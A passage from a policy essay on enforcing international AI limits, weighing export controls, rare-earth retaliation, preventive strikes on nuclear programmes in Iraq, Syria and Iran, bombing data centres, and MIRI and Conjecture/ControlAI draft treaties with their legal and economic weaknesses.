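| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
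| Additional 24% tariff on American goods | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Blacklist extension to majority-owned companies | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The United States and China wanted time to finish a larger deal. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that they had proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts after a summit in Washington in September, but had not finalised the plan. American courts had struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and China warned that it would adjust its own measures if the United States replaced those tariffs under another law.

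A short extension keeps each side's threat credible but gives companies little assurance. A manufacturer that needs dysprosium for the next five years can't rely on a promise that lasts until January, and it still needs a licence under the April rules. It has good reason to pay more for metal from Australia or the United States. China's controls may therefore weaken its dominance of rare earths, much as American controls have encouraged China to make its own chips.

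The American government has begun to pay for that change. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns the Californian mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years so that cheap Chinese metal could not ruin the company as it had ruined Molycorp. MP Materials plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. If a manufacturer's stock lasts three months and the new supply takes three years, China still has almost three years in which a cut-off would hurt that manufacturer.

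### When both sides hold a chokepoint

An ally can be very exposed to an export ban, as the Netherlands found in 2025. On 30 September its government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company finished most of its chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers could not replace them quickly, and Honda had to stop or slow production at several factories. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

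Mulder sees a dilemma for the United States, which wants to deter China with the threat of sanctions while becoming less dependent on Chinese trade. Sanctions work only if the two countries trade, because if their economies separated completely, neither would have much left to withhold from the other.

How soon an embargo does harm matters as well as how much harm it does. A ban on chips takes effect slowly because existing chips keep working, whereas a car factory without rare-earth magnets may close within weeks. Suppose a coalition cuts off chips to enforce an AI limit, and the target retaliates by cutting off rare earths. The target loses nothing for 12 months and then 10 units a month, while the coalition loses nothing for three months and then 5 units a month.

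After a year the coalition has lost 45 and the target nothing. The target's total losses exceed the coalition's only after month 21, even though the chip ban eventually makes its monthly losses twice as large as the coalition's. Voters and companies in the coalition would demand a settlement long before then. If the coalition had started with a two-year stock of rare earths, it would have lost nothing by month 24, while the target would have lost 120.

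A stockpile of rare earths would be cheap compared with the factories it would protect, because world trade in them is worth only a few billion dollars a year. But the coalition would have to buy it before announcing any limit, mostly from China, whose officials can refuse export licences.

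## Bombing nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

A preventive strike can destroy what a government already has, such as enriched uranium, which an embargo can't take away. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but after the strikes Iraq began a secret weapons programme and Iran shut out the inspectors who had been tracking its uranium.

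### Why a threat to bomb is hard to use

The main effect of a strike is delay, because the target can rebuild. Suppose the attacker values each year of delay at 20 points, and counts the retaliation, lost aircraft and diplomatic damage from a strike as a loss of 50. If the attacker knows every important site, the strike delays the programme by five years, a gain of 100 points. If the target has a hidden plant, the delay is only one year, a gain of 20. With a 60% chance of a hidden plant, the expected delay is 2.6 years, or 52 points, so the gain barely exceeds the loss. At 70%, the expected delay falls to 2.2 years, or 44 points, and the target has little reason to believe the threat. A government can therefore make such a threat less credible by digging tunnels that might hide a plant.

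A threat also gives the target time to move its equipment. An attacker that mainly wants to destroy a plant does better to attack without warning, and Israel gave neither Iraq nor Syria a public ultimatum before its raids. In Schelling's terms, both raids were brute force rather than coercion.

Even a threatened state that wants to comply may find it hard to do so safely. It has to show that it has no hidden plant, usually by letting inspectors in, but their findings could also help an attacker choose what to bomb. Once the programme is gone, the state has less to bargain with if the next demand concerns its missiles or who governs it.

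In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Israel's threats against a government that calls for its destruction are therefore easier to believe than the same threats from a distant country with less at stake.

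### Iraq after the Osirak raid

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for research. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* notes that Israel wanted to strike before the reactor began operating, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States held back some fighter aircraft it had sold to Israel, but only for a few months.

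Osirak was a poor way to make a bomb. Its design was not well suited to producing plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing if Iraq had tried. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led it to start a secret one. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder. It wasted a great deal of effort, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in the programme who later defected, said it grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid, although other Iraqi scientists have disputed parts of his account.

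Foreign governments knew little about the new programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20 and destroyed much equipment that weeks of bombing had missed. They could do this only because Iraq had lost the war and had to accept inspections under the ceasefire.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, argues that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. He is quoted in The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, which itself opposes such attacks. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that Iraq found it extremely difficult to continue in secret. Without the raid, Saddam Hussein might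 still have sought a bomb, and he would have had a working reactor to train his scientists.

The raid probably denied Iraq an easier route to plutonium. But Iraq failed to finish its bomb largely because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. If it had not invaded, it might have succeeded within a few years, using plants that Israel didn't know about. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can push a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

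### Why Syria did not rebuild

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped build it in secret. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it, but President Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel.

Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. Its silence let President Assad deny that he had lost anything important, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria levelled the site, let IAEA inspectors visit in 2008, and then refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

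Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor's design and had few nuclear scientists of its own, so it could not easily start again, whereas Iraq had oil money and a large scientific workforce. Syria also fell into civil war in 2011, and the Islamic State later occupied the area around the reactor, so it is hard to know how long the raid would have held Syria back in peacetime.

There are few other cases. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities, including Allied attacks on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water and Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* found that some such attacks delayed nuclear programmes, but that the conditions for success were limited.

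The record may make bombing look more effective than it would be against a well-hidden programme in peacetime. Attackers tend to choose facilities they think they can destroy, and many of the attacks took place during wars that were disrupting the target's programme anyway.

### How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

Iran spread its programme over several sites and put its most important plants underground. It built the main enrichment halls at Natanz beneath concrete and earth, and a second plant at Fordow inside a mountain. The first major attack on Natanz was a cyberattack.

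Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel developed together, according to most accounts, though neither has officially admitted it. It worked in four steps:

1. It reached the control computers at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet, probably on infected USB drives.
2. It looked for the particular equipment that set the speed of the centrifuges, and did nothing on other machines.
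3. It sped the rotors up for about 15 minutes, waited nearly a month, then slowed them almost to a stop. These changes put the rotors under stress that could break them.
4. It showed the operators normal readings while this happened.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and the Stuxnet computer worm had probably broken many of them. Outsiders could estimate the damage because IAEA inspectors were still visiting and counting the machines. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising, and estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed the nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

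Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers around the world. Iran could then remove it and protect its equipment against similar attacks. Such sabotage was cheaper and less deadly than bombing, and Iran did not expel the inspectors in response. But the sabotage worked only while Iran did not understand why its machines were failing.

### The strikes of June 2025

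In May 2025 Iran was running more than 100 cascades, each a group of about 160 to 180 centrifuges that pass uranium from one machine to the next. Iran and the United States were negotiating over the programme and planned to meet again in Oman on 15 June.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

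Israel attacked Iran for 12 days, hitting nuclear sites, missile stores and air defences and killing more than two dozen military commanders and nuclear scientists. Only the United States had bombs that could reach the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on them, while a submarine fired about two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Roughly a thousand people died in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

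Officials and experts disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained. CSIS points out that they were often answering different questions.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked early assessment by US military intelligence | Several months | Setback to the programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | Time to get a few cascades running |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms-control experts | About a year | Time to build one weapon |
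| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to develop weapons |

Restoring the whole programme would take much longer than making one bomb, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. A simple bomb needs about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, but making it from uranium already enriched to 60% takes only about 60 units, if Iran is willing to leave some of the useful uranium in the waste.

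An advanced Iranian centrifuge does roughly five units of work a year, so a cascade of 170 machines would do 850 and could finish the 60 units needed for a bomb in about a month. If bombing destroyed 99 out of 100 cascades, the one left could still enrich enough uranium for a bomb, as long as Iran kept its uranium already enriched to 60%. Iran would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which would take longer.

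That made the stockpile the most important thing to account for. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had checked all but eight kilograms of it. Much of the stockpile was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where the American missiles had blocked the entrances without destroying what was inside.

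### Why inspectors lost track of the uranium

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany then restored the UN sanctions on Iran. In November the agency's board demanded that Iran fully account for its uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

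In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium there. Iran replied that the attacks, and threats of more, had made normal inspections impossible. A record of what had survived would have helped its attackers, so Iran may have had a military reason to refuse even if it was not building a bomb.

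Iran had already limited inspections before the strikes. In February 2021, as part of its response to the American exit from the 2015 deal, it stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency access to its centrifuge workshops, so nobody outside Iran knew exactly how many centrifuges it had made. But until June 2025 inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. Now the agency says it can't provide information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

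### The war of 2026 and the Strait of Hormuz

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Grossi attended to advise them on how to verify an agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. It was the second time in nine months that bombing had begun during negotiations, which made it harder for Iran to believe that negotiating would protect it from attack.

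The attacks went well beyond nuclear sites and killed senior leaders. Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, Ali, as supreme leader. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, argue that the government survived because it had built many overlapping institutions to keep itself in power. They think the attempt to remove its leaders brought the government closer to its more radical members. They also criticise American mistakes, including bombing an elementary school, which killed 170 people, mostly children.

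Iran fired missiles or drones at all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz to its enemies and countries aligned with them. The strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran let some other ships through, charged tolls in Chinese currency and kept exporting its own oil. The price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran.

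American planners had long expected Iran to close the strait if attacked, but only as a last resort, because that would stop its own exports and anger China. Iran avoided much of this harm by closing the strait selectively. Although it could not defeat the American forces, it could make the war expensive for countries that had no part in the decision to bomb.

The two governments signed a memorandum in mid-June. Military Times published the text, which dealt with shipping first and left most nuclear questions for later:

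- Both sides would end military operations and refrain from threatening each other.
- Iran would let commercial ships pass without charge for 60 days, and the United States would lift its blockade within 30.
- The United States would allow Iranian oil exports and release frozen funds. It would end all sanctions as part of a final deal and help to arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction.
- Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. It agreed to deal with its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision, but the two sides still had to agree on how and when.
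- They would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, and Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was until then.

Nobody outside Iran could check the last promise, since the IAEA didn't know what state the programme was in. The memorandum also did little to make the promise of peace believable. While it was still new, President Trump said the United States would resume bombing if Iran did not "behave".

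The agreement broke down within weeks. The United States bombed Iran on 7 and 8 July, saying that Iran had attacked commercial ships, and Iran struck at American facilities in four Arab countries. Trump declared the memorandum over. American forces then carried out strikes on 13 consecutive nights, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, but it took these dates from the American military. *US resumes Iran port blockade, while Trump scraps proposed Hormuz shipping fee* (Alashray, Elwelly and Ramadan, 2026) reported on 14 July that the United States had also reimposed its blockade.

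The 60 days ran out on 17 August without the planned talks (MercoPress, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*, 2026). Around then, tanker traffic through the strait was 90% below normal, and thousands of sailors were stranded (Hilotin, *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*). The United States said it could keep up the blockade indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026).

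In November Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Holland (2026) reported in *Trump says no rush on Iran decision, looks to next year* that Trump then put off a decision on further large strikes until 2027, and that his administration said the blockade and sanctions were working.

The United States and Iran were not holding direct talks in early December. ANI's *We can finish them off whenever we want* (2026) reports that Trump threatened on 4 December to attack Iran "very quickly, very soon", but also said he was willing to wait. The United States had turned down repeated offers from the United Arab Emirates to arrange talks with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was still open to dialogue, although those who claimed to favour it had "attacked us three times".

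### Whether the strikes were worth their cost

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran also lost experienced scientists and much of the air defence that protected its remaining sites. Satellite images in July 2026 showed no repairs at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*.

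Eighteen months after the first strikes, no government has reported that Iran has a bomb, although according to the leaked American assessment it might have been able to build one in nine months. Iran may have lacked the equipment, or feared that Israeli spies would detect the work and prompt another attack. Either explanation would count in favour of the strikes, but Iran may also have chosen not to build a bomb, as it had before June 2025.

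The images of the bombed plants don't show what Iran has moved elsewhere. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). The same images showed work at this site but no repairs at the bombed plants. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025.

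Inspectors were still shut out of all the bombed sites in November 2026. In the previous three months they had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency didn't know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held any uranium. It also couldn't account for the 440.9 kilograms.

The value of a delay depends partly on how much warning other governments would get. Suppose that before the strikes Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in four weeks, and inspectors would have noticed within one. Other governments would then have had at least three weeks to respond. Suppose also that a small hidden plant would now need 40 weeks, but foreign spies have only a 50% chance of finding it before the material is ready. Production would then take ten times as long, but there would be a 50% chance that other governments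 got no warning.

Bombing may also have given Iran more reason to want a nuclear weapon. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the case for one may be growing inside Iran. In the earlier inequality, a strike raises *B*, the benefit of defying, if it convinces a government that only a bomb will keep it safe. But a strike also makes the government less likely to succeed in building one.

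The strikes probably delayed a full-scale programme by at least a year, and perhaps by several. They did much less to prevent a small secret programme, which is now the greater danger. The 2015 deal had kept Iran about a year away from producing enough material for one bomb, under inspection and without a war. But that deal was no longer available in 2025, so the realistic alternative to the strikes was a new agreement, which the two sides had not yet reached.

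### Data centres as targets

A coalition that banned a kind of AI might consider bombing data centres used to violate the ban. A large data centre would be much easier to find and hit than a centrifuge plant, but destroying it could achieve less.

| | Centrifuge plant | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Small, with low power use | Large, with high power use and visible cooling equipment |
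| Hardening | Iran put plants inside mountains | Hard to bury because of the heat |
| Rebuilding | Slow if skilled makers and parts are lost | Months if chips and power equipment are available |
| What can survive | Enriched uranium, designs and expertise | Copies of the model, code and expertise |

A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb a year might use no more than a few hundred kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, several hundred times as much, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The cooling units and power lines show up in satellite images, as they do at Huawei's Horinger site.

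A government could put the chips underground, but it would still need to get the heat out. An attacker could damage the cooling equipment or the electrical substation and stop the computers without reaching them. Large transformers can take years to replace if ordered in the usual way, though a determined government could take some from elsewhere. The government could also spread the work across many smaller data centres, but the work would run somewhat more slowly.

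The chips may be the hardest part to replace. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months, but it could buy them freely, whereas China would have to rely mainly on its own production. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If each has between a third and half the power of an H100, replacing the estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger would take about six to eight weeks of Huawei's output. Export controls would prolong the effect of a strike, but losing one site would not set China back far.

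The models the developer has already trained are much easier to save. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Iran's uranium was also compact enough to move by truck, but nobody could copy it. Inspectors could eliminate that stockpile by finding and diluting all 440.9 kilograms, but if they found a copy of a model, they couldn't tell whether there were others.

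The timing of a strike therefore matters even more than it did at Osirak. An attack before or during training could prevent a model from being made, at least for a while. Once training was finished, the developer could run a saved copy of the model on its remaining computers, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Bombing would then only limit how many copies could run at once.

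Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike the two leading AI powers. Even a weaker target could do great damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banking and other online services. A large data centre may run a forbidden model alongside ordinary business for thousands of customers, some in the attacker's own country, so bombing it could disrupt their services too.

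A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a forbidden model. Outsiders would need inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices on the chips to find that out. A government that had just lost one data centre to bombing would have good reason to refuse inspectors and monitoring devices at its others.

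## Draft AI treaties that would punish states outside them

Two groups have drafted treaties that begin with inspections and trade bans and keep force as a last resort. A government is more likely to let inspectors into its data centres before anyone has attacked one.

The idea of using force to uphold an AI treaty became widely known in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and should fear a war between countries less than a breach of the halt. He did not say who would decide that a data centre was rogue, or what governments should try before attacking it.

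MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It relies on the United States and China to lead, although the team accepts that neither is ready to. Another draft treaty, from the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, would let middle powers such as Germany, Japan and India start without either superpower.

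### Limits on training and chips

The MIRI draft measures training in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

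The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that training run. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in about three hours, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously.

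### What states outside would lose

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to restrain countries that never sign it.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. They would also need the technical staff's permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Manufacturers have used such processes since about 2011, and the resulting chips run phones, laptops and cars. A country that refused to join could therefore lose access to chips for these products as well as for AI.

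In a later post on how to treat non-parties, MIRI also suggested banning imports of AI services developed outside the coalition. Countries would get access to the coalition's computers as a reward for joining, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less of the cost. The draft treaty itself still lets non-parties rent monitored chips in member countries.

The ozone treaty exempted outsiders that kept to its limits from its trade restrictions, but the MIRI draft has no such exemption for chip sales. A country that trains no large models loses its chip supply just as a country racing towards ASI does. This gives both countries a reason to join, but no reason to show restraint while they stay outside. The draft's threat of force is better designed because it depends on what a country does.

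### When members could use force

The draft calls its harshest measures "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, members would first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. That member would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

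A member could act on "credible evidence" that someone was developing ASI or was about to start. The draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could prove about an unfinished model. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. Members could then look for a measurable breach of those limits. But a laboratory that secretly repeated DeepSeek's V3 training run could face the same response as one on the verge of ASI.

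An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first, only the United States and China would sit on it, and it could act only if both agreed. Challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, would also need both countries' agreement, so either could block one on its own soil. Treaty members could use force without the council's approval. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The treaty would therefore bind smaller members more tightly than its two leaders, who would rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other.

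Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the MIRI draft, concedes in *The Closing Window* that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force, which would weaken deterrence. However, Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own developers would also be worried enough to stop others. This is more plausible when the violator is a small country than when it has nuclear weapons.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it later if it seemed to be pursuing ASI. These terms would stop a country from importing chips as a member and then leaving with them. They would also make joining riskier, since a member's chips would be in known places where others could disable them. Scher and colleagues count that vulnerability as an advantage, and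 suggest that the United States and China could install switches to shut off each other's chips permanently.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so an outsider could catch up with a member that had to wait a year to leave. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably keep chips from outsiders or shut down one another's computers, and in that case expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

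### The middle-power proposal

The proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI would take effect once its members held at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would adopt inspection rules like those in the MIRI draft and press all other countries, including the United States and China, to accept them.

From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Members would also agree in advance on further penalties for particular kinds of dangerous research. As the research became more dangerous, they would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would all act at once, so that the target could foresee the penalty and would find it harder to retaliate against one member. In extreme cases, members would claim a right to use force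 in self-defence.

The drafters hope for a tipping point like the one the ozone treaty reached, where each new member makes it harder for other states to stay out. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

The population threshold is harder to meet than the GDP threshold. The European Union and Britain produce about a fifth of the world's output but have only about 6% of its people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to meet it. The EU and India could probably meet both thresholds together. Their territory would include ASML, but not TSMC or the South Korean memory makers, because neither threshold measures control over AI. The ozone treaty's threshold, by contrast, counted consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

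### What it would cost to sanction a superpower

Pressure makes sense only if the harm it is likely to avert exceeds the losses of those applying it, and small coalitions do badly on this test against superpowers. The United States produces about 26% of world output and China about 17%. Suppose a coalition that produces 20% cut off trade with both, and each cutoff reduced income on each side by 1% of world output. The coalition would lose 10% of its income, the United States about 4% and China about 6%. If the coalition grew to 50% of world output and its trade with the two countries grew in proportion, it would still lose 10%, but the United States would lose about 10% and China about 15%.

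Whether a 10% loss is worth accepting depends on what members believe about ASI. Suppose they value their future at 30 years of income and think unrestrained development has a 10% chance of destroying it. The expected harm is then three years' income. If sanctions have a 5% chance of preventing that harm, they are worth 0.15 years' income, which equals the loss from a year and a half of sanctions. If both chances were 20%, sanctions would be worth 1.2 years' income, or the loss from 12 years of them.

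Even when sanctions make sense for the coalition, each member would gain by letting the others bear the cost. If one country's departure reduced the chance of success only from 5% to 4.5%, that country would lose 0.015 years' income in expected safety but save 0.1 years' income annually. A superpower could also offer it chips or a trade deal. The drafters acknowledge this and suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave, but those would also make governments more reluctant to join.

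Many middle powers also depend on the United States for defence. In the nuclear cases, the United States could threaten to withdraw protection from South Korea, but here South Korea would be threatening its protector. Middle powers also use foreign AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that depending on American or Chinese systems would expose their economies and politics to decisions made elsewhere. That dependence gives them a reason to want limits, but also gives the superpowers another way to retaliate.

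In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls the proposal honest about what middle powers would have to do to change how the superpowers develop AI, and thinks this honesty shows why they can't. He describes it as an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps" and large rewards for defection, which governments with different politics would never all accept. He expects Americans to see it as foreigners trying to regulate their economy without their consent, and governments that already feel exposed to resent being asked to sacrifice their national interests for a global cause. He would rather middle powers strengthened their defences against misuse of AI and its economic effects.

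The drafters answer that ASI threatens those national interests directly. A middle power that sits out the race may lose its independence to whichever superpower wins, even if the technology can be controlled. A government that believed this would have much less to lose by joining a treaty. Leicht himself thinks some countries might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly for them. Those with important chip companies would have leverage, though he says using it would be "economically suicidal".

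Conjecture and ControlAI concede that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks ASI is close. Suppose its leaders value the expected benefits of ASI at 400 and would lose 50 a year under isolation. If they expect to need ten years, they would lose 500 and should stop. If they expect to need two, they would lose only 100 and would probably continue, believing that ASI would let them break the embargo. Sanctions are therefore most likely to work early, when fewer governments are convinced that they are necessary. If members waited until sanctions could no longer work, they would have to consider attacking a nuclear-armed superpower.

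### Whether AI research can count as an armed attack

Both drafts appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. The middle-power proposal would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The MIRI draft would have members recognise that defending themselves against ASI may require them to act first. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

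Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and a developer that accidentally lost control of its system would not have intended an attack. The usual test for using force before an attack also requires a threat so immediate that there is no time for any other response, but a training run may last months.

The best legal argument for the drafts is that a state's last chance to defend itself against ASI might come during training, if ASI could not be stopped once it existed. Some lawyers, and the British and American governments in their policies on terrorism, judge whether an attack is imminent partly by whether a state will get another chance to defend itself. But this argument normally assumes that someone is planning an attack. It would also allow any government that feared a rival's new technology to strike first.

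Members could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but they could not take away a non-party's rights under the UN Charter. Under Article 103, Charter obligations override conflicting obligations in any other treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes show that governments sometimes use force this way, but not that the law allows it. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

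The Security Council could remove most of the legal doubt by authorising force. This is conceivable under the MIRI draft, because the United States and China would both have joined the treaty, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto it. Under the middle-power proposal, the target would often be able to veto the authorisation.

### Whether leaders who saw the danger would need threats

If governments feared ASI enough, they might need much less enforcement. The usual case for racing to build ASI assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control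 of it. Even if they kept control, whoever ran it could probably overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like nobody to build, and it races only if it expects others to. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

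10*p* > 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above one-third. Verification could provide that much confidence without any punishment. If racing alone were worth 9, *p* would have to exceed two-thirds. If it were worth 15, the state would race whatever its rival did, and only denial or a penalty could stop it.

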